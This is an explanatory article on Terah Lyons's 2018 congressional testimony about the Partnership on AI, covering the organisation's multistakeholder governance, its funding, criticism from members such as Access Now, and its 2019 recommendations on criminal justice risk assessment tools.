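# Terah Lyons's 2018 House Testimony on the Partnership on AI and AI Governance

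## The hearing, the witness and the Partnership on AI

On 18 April 2018, Terah Lyons, the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI (PAI), testified before the Subcommittee on Information Technology of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Partnership is a nonprofit that large technology companies set up in 2016 to study and formulate best practices for artificial intelligence. Lyons presented it as a way of governing AI in which companies, academics and civil society groups would work out together how to build and use the technology responsibly, and would share what they learned with lawmakers. She did not argue for or against any particular law.

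Some AI companies still favour this approach. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for the industry, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms. Eight years earlier, Lyons had described a looser arrangement, a forum that would recommend practices but could not enforce them. Her testimony gave Congress an early account of how AI companies might set norms for their own technology with outsiders taking part.

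Lyons used two terms throughout her testimony without defining them. Multistakeholder governance means setting norms for a technology through a body in which companies, academics and civil society groups (non-governmental, non-commercial organisations such as Amnesty International) all take part. It differs from regulation, which a public authority imposes, and from industry self-regulation, in which companies agree on rules among themselves. Another witness that day, Gary Shapiro, gave an example of self-regulation. His trade association had gathered the makers of wearable health devices, who agreed on voluntary rules for handling their customers' data. The second term, best practice, means a recommended way of building or using AI that organisations adopt voluntarily and that has no legal force of its own.

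### Three hearings on AI

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. Between February and April 2018 they held three hearings titled "Game Changers". At the first, on 14 February, Hurd said he wanted to finish the series with a clear idea of what it would take for the United States to remain the world leader in AI (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Game Changers*, 2018). The committee also announced the more practical aim of defining criteria for the government's own understanding and adoption of the technology.

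The February witnesses came from Intel, Georgia Tech, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the chipmaker Nvidia. They already disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what government should do. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel asked lawmakers to use "a light touch", while Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech wanted algorithms that outsiders could inspect and whose decisions could be explained. On 7 March, the House Oversight Committee called officials from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security to explain how government could use AI.

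The third hearing, on 18 April, took up the hardest subject of the series. In its notice, the House Oversight Committee named "one central question" for the whole series, the appropriate role of government in dealing with the challenges and opportunities of AI. Members were to consider the merits and drawbacks of government involvement in problems such as bias, privacy, transparency and global competitiveness.

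The week before the hearing, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had appeared before Congress, following recent news that Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had improperly obtained personal information about as many as 87 million Facebook users. At the first hearing Kelly had spoken mostly about the lack of diversity in the AI workforce and about biased software in criminal sentencing. She opened this one with privacy, saying that consumers needed new protections "whether Congress passes new laws or industry adopts new practices." Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, recalled a visit to Silicon Valley about nine years earlier at which Facebook staff took the view that Americans should get used to having less privacy. Facebook was also one of the Partnership's founders, but nobody on the subcommittee raised this with Lyons, and in her spoken remarks she referred to the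 founders only as some of the largest technology companies.

She was one of four witnesses:

- Gary Shapiro was president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade association of 2,200 American companies that also runs the CES electronics show in Las Vegas.
- Jack Clark was strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a San Francisco research organisation with a seat on the Partnership's board.
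- Terah Lyons spoke for the Partnership, which by then had more than 50 member organisations.
- Ben Buchanan was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where he studied cybersecurity and how nations deploy technology.

The session lasted a little over an hour and a half, and Lyons was not its main focus. Kelly directed almost all of her first round of questions to Buchanan. Connolly invited Lyons to add to Clark's answer about cyberattacks, but she had nothing to add. Hurd was the only member who asked her a question of his own by name. Route Fifty (2018), a publication for state and local officials, covered the hearing at some length and quoted Clark and Buchanan but did not mention Lyons.

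### How the Partnership began

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, whose full name was the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Their press release, preserved in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), committed the members to conduct research, publish it under an open licence and recommend best practices. The founding companies would supply money and research resources and share the leadership with outsiders. The Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

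Lists of the founders differ in length. The press release lists five companies, counting Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, as one. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. The biography that Lyons gave the subcommittee names seven founders because it includes Apple and counts DeepMind and Google separately.

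Lyons described the Partnership's three purposes to the subcommittee in nearly the same words the Partnership had used at its founding. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) listed them the day after the launch. The Partnership was to work out best practices, help the public understand AI, and give anyone interested a place to discuss how the technology affects people and society.

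One of the Partnership's first two co-chairs and a journalist at *Fortune* gave different reasons why competitors would form it together. The co-chair, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, gave a public-spirited one. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, argued that AI's potential depended on public engagement and ethical discussion as well as on good algorithms, and called for new models of collaboration and accountability. To the journalist, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, the project seemed at least partly an effort to defuse public fears about AI while its members were competing to sell products that used it. The companies' own words lend some support to Parloff's inference. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, listed improved customer trust among the benefits. Two years later Lyons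 (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, called trust "critical to the adoption of AI". The founders had a commercial interest in the Partnership's success and said so fairly openly, though this doesn't make their public-spirited reasons insincere.

Lyons compressed the Partnership's history in her spoken testimony when she told the subcommittee that the companies had founded it "in conjunction with" groups from civil society, academia and the nonprofit world. The companies announced the Partnership by themselves in 2016. They promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, said they would invite academics, nonprofits and ethics specialists to join it, and were still in talks with two scientific organisations. Other organisations joined the Partnership over the following year. By October 2017 it had 32 partners, some of which had joined that May, and it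 then added 21 more, including Amnesty International and Nvidia. Lyons's written testimony is closer to this sequence because it traces the Partnership's formation first to "leading technologists" who saw a need for shared practices and dialogue.

### Terah Lyons

Lyons came to the job from the Obama White House, where she was a policy adviser to the US Chief Technology Officer in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She helped set up and direct the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, for which officials consulted industry, researchers, civil society and international groups before recommending a national policy on AI. Stanford HAI's *Terah Lyons*, a short profile, credits her with helping to form the first federal domestic policy strategy on AI. Her other White House work was closer to conventional regulation, so she already had some experience of federal rulemaking when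 she described a voluntary forum to Congress in 2018. She led White House efforts to bring civil and commercial drones into US airspace, oversaw regulatory matters in robotics and advised on policy for automated vehicles.

After the White House she held a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. The Partnership on AI announced her appointment as its head on 17 October 2017, almost exactly six months before she testified. Much of the organisation had yet to be set up when she arrived. The announcement listed her tasks as forming a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, setting priorities for each subject area, and creating working groups to study and formulate best practices. Three working groups existed by the time of the hearing. Because the organisation was so new, much of her testimony describes what it hoped to do.

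Lyons left the Partnership on 31 January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and already a member of the Partnership's board, became acting executive director while the board looked for a permanent one. In her farewell message in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, Lyons wrote that the Partnership had gone from "an experiment in multi-stakeholder design to a lasting institution". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-wrote the statement, had been Suleyman's co-chair at the founding. Because he and Lyons had both led the Partnership, their praise is weak evidence of what it achieved.

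### What Lyons submitted and what she said

Lyons gave her testimony in two prepared versions, a written text and a speech of about five minutes, and then answered members' questions. The two versions overlap but describe the Partnership slightly differently.

The written testimony is the fullest version. Its five parts cover the promise of AI, the formation of the Partnership and the need it serves, its goals, its early work, and what comes next for the Partnership and for AI governance. It lists four goals because Lyons added support for socially beneficial AI projects to the three purposes of 2016. An appendix contains a note on membership and the tenets, eight general principles that the members said they shared. The written testimony also includes several statements about the Partnership's character that are not in the speech. Lyons wrote that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization",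 though it meant to be a resource to policymakers. She also wrote that partners would contribute to its decisions but no single partner would dictate them, and that it was developing a programme to help civil society organisations bear the cost of taking part in work that is often unpaid.

Lyons listed possible results of the Partnership's work in her speech but not in her written testimony. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, she said the work could include research, standards development, policy recommendations, best practice guidelines or codes of conduct. She also told members that she hoped to give policymakers and the public the information they needed to "hold technologists accountable" for ethical standards. This goes further than mutual learning, and it assumes that someone outside the companies will hold technologists accountable.

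In answering questions, Lyons did not always speak for the Partnership. When Hurd asked how soon AI systems might handle general tasks instead of narrow ones, she said that the Partnership had no view and that its members disagreed, then gave her own guess of "probably decades". When he asked whether the authorities should be allowed to use algorithms to predict who will commit a crime, she again said that there was no formal position, and added that any discussion of such tools had to consider the communities they affect. Her most substantial contribution was on bias, which she discussed without being asked. She explained that bias can enter through the data, through the algorithms and through the people who build them. It also shows in the outcomes, when a system does outsized harm to vulnerable groups who had no part in its development. Hurd called her explanation "incredibly helpful".

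The online transcript of the hearing omits all four written statements and prints a notice in their place that the graphics are not available. It therefore lacks the tenets, the disclaimer about lobbying and most of what Lyons wrote about how the Partnership was to run. The National Security Archive, a research library at George Washington University, keeps a complete copy of her statement, catalogued as *Statement for the Record* (2018).

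At the end of the hearing, Hurd left the record open for two weeks for members to submit further written questions. The published transcript contains no such questions and no later answers from Lyons, and none appear to have been published elsewhere.

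## Who takes part and who decides in the Partnership's model

Lyons based her case for the Partnership on one warning in her written testimony, that if a gulf opened between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects, "we will both limit progress and cause harm in the process." She did not claim that such a gulf already existed. She added that every member had accepted this premise on joining. It suits a mixed membership because companies have reason to fear slower progress and human rights groups exist to prevent harm.

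Lyons argued that the social effects of AI are too complex for any one organisation or discipline to work out alone, and that a mixed group has more perspectives to draw on. This is a reasonable argument for consulting widely, but it only partly justifies a body in which companies and nonprofits sit together. She also assumed that organisations can speak for the people AI affects, most of whom belong to none of them. She partly acknowledged this problem when she wrote that the Partnership still lacked constituencies "needed but not often heard" in technology governance. Finally, she assumed that companies would build their products differently after listening, but didn't explain why they would do so when the advice was expensive to follow. Critics later concentrated on this point.

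### Seats and votes

When Lyons testified, more than 120 representatives of the Partnership's roughly 50 members were contributing to its first working groups, each covering one subject area. Members chose which groups to join. Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit, and the board was split evenly between companies and nonprofits, as the founders had promised.

Lyons promised that partners would "never individually dictate" decisions. This means Google or Amazon could not impose a conclusion alone, but several companies with the same interest might still push one through, or block it, together.

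The Partnership repeats this promise in its bylaws, which require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, according to its undated *Transparency and Governance* page. The directors approve the overall research programme but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects, so a company should not be able to use its board seat to block a recommendation it dislikes. The board must also approve every new partner, which gives the companies' directors a say in which of their critics may join.

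The Partnership has kept equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors on its board. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, as it stood before August 2025, listed 18 directors, nine of them from companies. One came from OpenAI, which Lyons had listed separately from the large companies in 2018. The other nine included three university academics, a director from the BBC and one from the Ford Foundation. Only Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) came from a civil liberties organisation, so directors in the nonprofit seats do not necessarily represent the people AI affects.

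In August 2025 the Partnership on AI replaced three directors. DeepMind and IBM each kept a seat, with one employee succeeding another, while a law school academic left and Christina Colclough, a workers' rights advocate, joined. The chair stayed with founding companies until 2026. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is listed as chair in every tax filing from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple later held the post. Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, became chair in 2026.

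### Money and the agenda

The founding companies paid for the Partnership's start with multi-year grants. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a compilation of the tax filings, shows contributions of about $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018, of which the Partnership spent less than $4 million in those years. The resulting reserve gave it some independence, since no funder could stop its work by withholding a single year's money. But the Partnership spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell by about half, from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it ran a surplus again, on revenue of about $9 million.

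Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The philanthropic money includes $750,000 that the MacArthur Foundation granted in 2025 for a little more than three years, according to the foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* page. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund.

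The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so companies cannot use that money to influence it by reserving the funds for projects they favour. But companies contribute annually, and the Partnership has to keep enough of them willing to pay.

Nonprofits pay no dues, according to Leibowicz (2025) in *Regulating Reality*. Leibowicz heads the Partnership's work on AI and the media, so is an informed but interested witness. Free membership does not cover the staff time that working groups require, and the "full program of support" in Lyons's testimony was meant to fill that gap. Later records contain some evidence of this support. The Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023) includes $222,868 in grants, about 4% of programme spending, though not all of it necessarily went to civil society groups. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Partnership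 on AI* lists a grant to WITNESS, a human rights organisation, for "Co-Chair Sponsorship". That looks like the kind of help Lyons had in mind, but it is thin evidence of a full programme.

Companies are a small minority of the partners. In its annual report for 2020, the Partnership on AI counted 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. Companies make up a larger share of the board, the budget and the participants in at least some projects. Leibowicz examined two projects on synthetic media (images, audio and video generated or substantially altered by AI) and named more companies than civil society groups among the participants.

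| | Companies | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner organisations, 2020 | 17 | 81 | Partnership on AI |
| Directors, before August 2025 | 9 | 9 | Partnership on AI |
| Participants named in two synthetic media projects | 10 | 9 | Leibowicz |
| Share of revenue, 2025 | 53% | 47% | Partnership on AI |

Board seats and funding matter less if the Partnership never takes up important subjects. In October 2020 a House antitrust subcommittee concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding members of the Partnership, were monopolies, and that large technology companies had used AI to extend their advantage. Lyons told VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, that the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in this concentration of power and had formed no committee to study it. The Partnership did have a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely. There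 is no evidence that the companies kept research on concentrated power off the agenda, but they hold half the seats on the board that approves the research programme.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019, hoping to help establish evidence-based policies and best practices and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. In its announcement, it called a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives essential, which is close to Lyons's argument. One of its staff was already on the European Union's expert group on AI, and Access Now saw the Partnership as a chance to continue that work more broadly. It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments had to add binding safeguards.

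Access Now resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it complained that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Another reason for leaving was that Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It accepted that the Partnership, whose members held radically different views, could not adopt that position.

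The disagreement over bans was foreseeable in 2019, and since the Partnership was a forum for voluntary practices, it seems unfair to blame it for not demanding prohibitions. The complaints about participation and company behaviour are harder to dismiss, because they concern the purpose Lyons had described to Congress. But Access Now gave no examples of decisions that had excluded civil society or companies that had ignored its advice.

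Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. One of her examples was a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, which the Partnership oversaw and Facebook and Microsoft joined. This is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because Leibowicz describes the competition as Facebook's own, and joining a research contest is not the same as changing a product. Lyons also cited the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check her claim.

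Some members who stayed were more positive. Andrea Dehlendorf of United for Respect, a workers' group, called one of the Partnership's committees "a valuable forum for debating AI's impact on workers". Lartease Tiffith of Amazon valued the Partnership as a convener, and Michael Spranger of Sony AI called its approach "key to driving change in large corporate organizations". The Partnership chose these quotations for its annual report, so they are hardly a fair sample. Dehlendorf and Tiffith praised the discussions, which Access Now had also enjoyed. Of the three, only Spranger, a company employee, credited the Partnership with changing companies.

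### Other departures

The Chinese search company Baidu joined in October 2018, when the Partnership had more than 70 members, as Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post*. It was the first member from China. The Partnership quoted Lyons in its announcement of Baidu's admission as saying that any conversation about AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation".

Baidu had left the Partnership by June 2020, which made its conversation less complete by Lyons's own standard. Jack Clark, who had testified beside Lyons, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 202* that the reasons were unclear (Clark, 2020). Some people suggested money, which puzzled Clark because the dues were small next to Baidu's profits. He also noted the growing tension between the United States and China over AI and worried about where shared discussions could take place if the Partnership could not host them.

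The Partnership on AI listed about 140 partners in March 2026, including three United Nations agencies. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, were members in October 2020 but are not on the 2026 list. The list gives no dates or reasons for their departures, so they should not be counted as protests. Without these groups, the Partnership has fewer of the prominent rights organisations that could make its mixed membership convincing. Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, is not on the list either.

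### Do the companies control it?

The most detailed criticism from inside the membership came before Access Now left, in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, then a Partnership member. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California law that would expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The researcher and several colleagues opposed such tools altogether and thought the draft treated them as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague wrote in an internal email: "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." On this view, the nonprofits' names made the statement look more independent than it was. The Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" what the Lab tried to say. His researchers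 urged him to withdraw, but the Lab stayed and was still a partner in March 2026.

The emails are good evidence of how some nonprofit members felt but weaker evidence of how the Partnership reached its decisions. After criticism, the staff added to the final statement that many experts thought a risk score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing. The former researcher called this a meek and easy concession because none of the Partnership's major companies sold risk-scoring tools.

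Amazon and Microsoft did sell facial recognition, and on that topic the Partnership published an educational guide but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said the Partnership judged each topic by where it could have the most effect. Two cases cannot prove that commercial interests decided when it spoke out. A simpler explanation is that a body seeking consensus takes no position when its members disagree too much. Taking no position still suited the companies better than the campaigners, because sales could continue without any changes.

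Academic criticism has relied heavily on Access Now. For example, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), a paper on how technology ethics works in practice, concludes in a footnote that the civil society partners "do not appear to have significant influence". The evidence it cites is Access Now's resignation letter, so it adds little independent support.

Leibowicz argues that many of the Partnership's civil society members seek to work with industry because it advances their work and makes it technically stronger. Leibowicz also regards tension over industry's role as normal, and borrows a definition of multistakeholder work in which the participants "consciously deal with power and conflict". *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on what it might mean to make AI more democratic, describes multistakeholder bodies as one way to bring more people into decisions about the technology. It credits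 the Partnership with initial, non-binding agreements on generative AI among several organisations. Another way to involve more people is to ask large numbers of the public directly, which can be cumbersome and costly.

Campaign groups in the Partnership were also free to oppose its member companies elsewhere. The ACLU had a representative on the Partnership's board in 2018, and by 2020 it had led or supported campaigns to ban a technology that two other members were selling. The ACLU was still a partner in March 2026.

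## How shared principles were to become practice

Partnership members as different as Amazon and the ACLU said they shared the same eight tenets. In her written testimony, Lyons explained how the Partnership planned to put them into practice. The tenets and the Partnership's goals had shaped six subject areas, called thematic pillars. Working groups would study each area and recommend best practices, which she hoped developers would use. By April 2018 the Partnership had formed its first working groups, but most of their work lay ahead.

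### Eight tenets and six pillars

The first tenet commits members to seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. The next four, on openness and consultation, commit them to educate and listen to the public, support open research and dialogue on AI's implications, make AI research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, and involve businesses that understand particular fields. Under the sixth, members agree to protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, make the technology reliable, and oppose uses that would violate international conventions or human rights. The last two call for AI systems that people can understand and for a culture of cooperation among scientists and engineers.

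It is hard to find conduct that these tenets clearly forbid. Suppose a company sells courts software that scores defendants with a secret formula. According to the seventh tenet, it is important that people can understand and interpret AI systems "for purposes of explaining the technology". The company could publish a general account of how such software works and claim to have followed the tenet, because it doesn't specify who must be able to understand a system or in how much detail. The clause on human rights is firmer because it commits members to oppose something, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a violation has occurred.

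At the hearing, Hurd asked for AI's equivalent of the three rules in *I, Robot* and suggested that the first might be the ability to audit an algorithm's decisions. Buchanan replied that requiring explanations can reduce a system's performance, and that in medicine people might not care how a system diagnoses cancer if it does so very well. Lyons said there was "no easy answer". When Hurd asked for other candidates, she offered the tenets, describing them as eight rules governing members' behaviour "at a very broad level". According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, she added that a central project still ahead was "figuring out how to actually operationalize those tenets" so that developers could practise them.

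The pillars divided that project by subject, and three of them had working groups.

| Thematic pillar | Main concerns | Working group by April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, labor and the economy | Lost jobs, new kinds of work and sharing the gains | Yes |
| Safety-critical AI | Safe use in fields such as healthcare and transport | Yes |
| Fair, transparent and accountable AI | Bias in data and design, and explaining results | Yes |
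| Collaborations between people and AI systems | Helping doctors, drivers and others to work with AI | No |
| Social and societal influences of AI | Privacy, democracy, manipulation and human rights | No |
| AI and social good | Projects in education, housing, public health and sustainability | No |

Lyons wrote that the Partnership would also pay for independent studies of best practices, publish informational material, and consult industries that AI might affect, such as finance and telecommunications. She wrote much less about adoption. Neither version of her testimony describes a requirement that members follow the recommendations or a way to check whether they had. The Partnership intended to work with both those who accepted its guidance and those who did not.

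### Criminal justice as a test case

Lyons used criminal justice as her example in her opening statement. She called bias in the data used to train algorithms "inevitable", and said the Partnership also had to talk to the people using such algorithms in the justice system so that they understood the technology's limits. Later she distinguished between bias in data, in algorithms and in outcomes.

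Risk assessment tools are statistical models that turn facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the likelihood of a future event, such as missing a court date. The data may be biased because police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. The designers may also make a poor choice about what to predict. As a result, one group may spend more time in jail.

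Lyons told Hurd that the Partnership had no formal position on predicting crime, and she warned against applying technology out of context, in areas where it might not be appropriate. A year later the Partnership had reached a position on part of Hurd's question, the use of risk scores to detain people.

The Partnership published its findings on 26 April 2019, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). The work had begun with California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, and then expanded to the whole country. MIT researchers had criticised the Partnership's staff over the bill. According to the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Partnership staff wrote the document, about 30 to 40 partner organisations made suggestions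 or wrote parts of it, and the working group on fairness, transparency and accountability contributed most. The Partnership had more than 80 members by then, so perhaps half took no part. It warned readers not to treat the document as the view of any particular member.

This was the Partnership's first research report, according to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren’t ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*. Alice Xiang, a Partnership researcher, declined to name the organisations that had contributed. Withholding the names may have made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody could hold a particular company to the result.

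### Ten requirements

The Partnership on AI set out ten minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, far more specific than its tenets. The first three concern accuracy and bias. Training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict. This is difficult because courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested. Developers could correct the data with surveys of crime victims, but the Partnership knew of no tool built that way.

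Developers must also measure and reduce bias in the model itself, but definitions of fairness conflict. One definition, calibration within groups, requires a given score to mean the same probability of reoffending in every group. Another, equal opportunity, requires people who would not reoffend to be equally likely to get a high score in every group. A tool can rarely satisfy both. Suppose, for example, that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do, so the tool is calibrated. If 50 people in the first group score high, 20 of the 60 who will not reoffend get a high score, a false alarm rate of 33%. If only 20 people in the second group score high, the rate is 8 out of 72, or 11%. The Partnership did not choose between the definitions. It recommended avoiding tools that did extremely badly on either and comparing the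 results of several methods.

The third requirement is that a tool not combine different predictions in one score. Someone who might miss a hearing for lack of childcare poses a different problem from someone who might commit a violent offence, and a text message reminder may be enough to get the first person to court.

Three more requirements deal with the judges and court staff who use the scores. Predictions must be easy to interpret and come with a measure of their uncertainty, and the people who use them must be trained in the tool's limits. The Partnership cited a study of one five-level tool in which only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or were rearrested before trial, though a judge might reasonably guess that the top level meant a risk of 80% or more. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already required written warnings with one commercial tool's scores, but the Partnership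 thought judges might stop noticing a disclaimer they saw on every file.

The last four requirements are about public control:

- Policymakers, rather than toolmakers alone, must make the policy choices, such as how much risk justifies detention.
- Governments must not use tools whose makers claim trade secrecy to prevent scrutiny, and must open the designs and training data to researchers.
- Defendants must have access to a record of how the tool scored them, so that they can challenge it.
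- Each jurisdiction must publish regular independent audits.

The ban on trade secrecy would rule out the secret formula that the seventh tenet might allow. In this case, the working groups turned a vague principle into a usable rule, as Lyons had said they would. However, most of the requirements are addressed to governments, while Lyons had spoken of tenets that developers could practise. The Partnership wrote that setting standards was "essential work for policymakers" and that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points.

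### Where the members disagreed

An overwhelming majority of the experts the Partnership on AI consulted agreed that the tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. They disagreed on whether better tools ever could be. Some doubted that anyone could collect good enough data, while others, VentureBeat reported, thought algorithms could do better than biased judges. Many members also feared that governments would set standards that were easy to meet. Buchanan had given Congress a similar warning about weak best practices.

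The compromise could be read in different ways. Vanian (2019), in *Law Enforcement Shouldn't Rely Entirely on A.I. to Decide Whether to Detain*, saw its main message as being that AI was a useful tool with significant limits. VentureBeat stressed that current tools were unfit to automate bail decisions. Both readings are defensible, because the Partnership opposed automatic detention but thought it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. It also gave governments a choice between no longer using the tools in detention decisions and trying to improve them.

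### What courts and lawmakers did next

The first endorsement came within days from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that backs a risk assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), Arnold Ventures agreed with the Partnership's principles, defended validated risk assessments as a way to reduce racial bias, and pointed out that it already published the tool's formula. It announced no changes to the tool, so its support shows only that it agreed with the principles.

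California then passed a law that overlaps with several of the ten requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019), or SB 36, requires local agencies to test their pretrial tools for accuracy and bias at least every three years, using local data where they can, and to publish how each tool weights and scores its questions. There is little basis for crediting the Partnership with the law, since the bill was introduced in December 2018, almost five months before the Partnership published its findings, and the final text does not mention them. The law also does not address the most difficult requirement, because the state's annual reports must count released people who face new charges, which still measures what police and prosecutors do.

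SB 36 produced visible changes. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page includes annual data, validation studies of four tools and a report on reducing bias, first released in January 2023. The Partnership wanted this sort of disclosure, but agencies made these disclosures because the law required them.

In November 2020, 56% of California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have brought SB 10 into force, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). VentureBeat's *The unavoidable glaring problem with California’s Prop 25 to replace cash bail* drew on the Partnership's findings before the vote. But the bail bond industry had campaigned against the law to protect its business, and HuffPost also listed Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California among the opponents. Because the law already had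 such strong opponents, the Partnership's influence was probably small.

The defeat stopped California from making the tools compulsory, but counties could still use them. In the 2025–26 legislative session, the Judicial Council of California urged lawmakers to reject AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, unless they exempted the courts. It argued that the bill would take away pretrial risk assessment and leave defendants in jail longer, and that its sponsors had overlooked existing safeguards.

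In March 2020 Attorney General William Barr told prison officials to consider scores from PATTERN, a tool for predicting reoffending, when choosing prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Partnership on AI staff objected in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*. An earlier version of PATTERN had given its lowest risk rating to 7% of Black men and 30% of white men, the Partnership noted in its annual report. The Justice Department had removed two questions thought to worsen racial disparities in January 2020, before the staff objected, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*. The department was still reviewing PATTERN in the institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Sipes, in *Risk Assessment Still Has Issues Regarding Race Disparities*, quotes an official review that found the tool still overpredicted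 reoffending for some racial groups.

Web searches turn up no court opinion, statute or bill analysis that cites the Partnership's 2019 findings, though legal databases may contain some.

### Guidance for developers

The Partnership's later projects were closer to what Lyons had described to Hurd, because they gave AI developers something to use in their own work. Courts and legislatures were never the Partnership's main audience.

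ABOUT ML, for example, is a project to make documenting machine learning systems standard practice across the industry, so that others can see how developers built them. In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, recommended it as a model for government agencies, according to the Partnership on AI (whose annual report misnames the body as the National Security Council). This endorsement was more useful than Arnold Ventures' because the commission was asking agencies to act. But it was not independent, since the commissioners included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who also chaired the Partnership's board. It also does not establish that any agency or company changed its documentation.

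The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership opened to the public in November 2020, collects reports of AI failures, much as aviation authorities keep records of accidents. It had more than 1,000 reports at its launch. One concerns a man who was reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The Partnership suggested that a product manager could search for such cases before releasing a translation service. This is a sensible use, but the annual report gives no example of a manager who changed a product after searching the database.

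The Partnership later published a framework for synthetic media, with case studies of its use, and guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Case studies are better evidence of adoption than a list of supporters because they describe particular decisions. But to show that the framework caused those decisions, a reviewer, preferably an independent one, would have to compare them with what the organisations did before. Without such comparisons, it is hard to settle Access Now's complaint that membership did not change how companies behaved.

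The seventh tenet concerns explanation. In interviews in 2019, the Partnership's researchers found that most organisations using methods to explain AI decisions did so to help their own engineers fix the models, and seldom to inform the people those decisions affected. In February 2020, the Partnership held a follow-up workshop for developers, designers, policymakers and lawyers on how explanations could reach a wider audience. The interviews provide a useful baseline, and repeating them would be a fairly easy way to find out whether practice has changed.

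## What the testimony said to Congress about regulation

Lyons neither proposed nor opposed any law. In her written testimony, she offered lawmakers research on "policies around the development and usage" of AI systems. The Partnership did not lobby, but its work could include policy recommendations.

Lyons made her clearest remark about policy after Kelly asked how well AI could stop online crimes such as sex trafficking and identity theft. Buchanan replied that technology would not replace policy, and Lyons agreed that "policy is certainly part of the answer", along with technology and further research. She was discussing how to use AI against crime, so the remark is weak evidence that she wanted new rules for AI itself.

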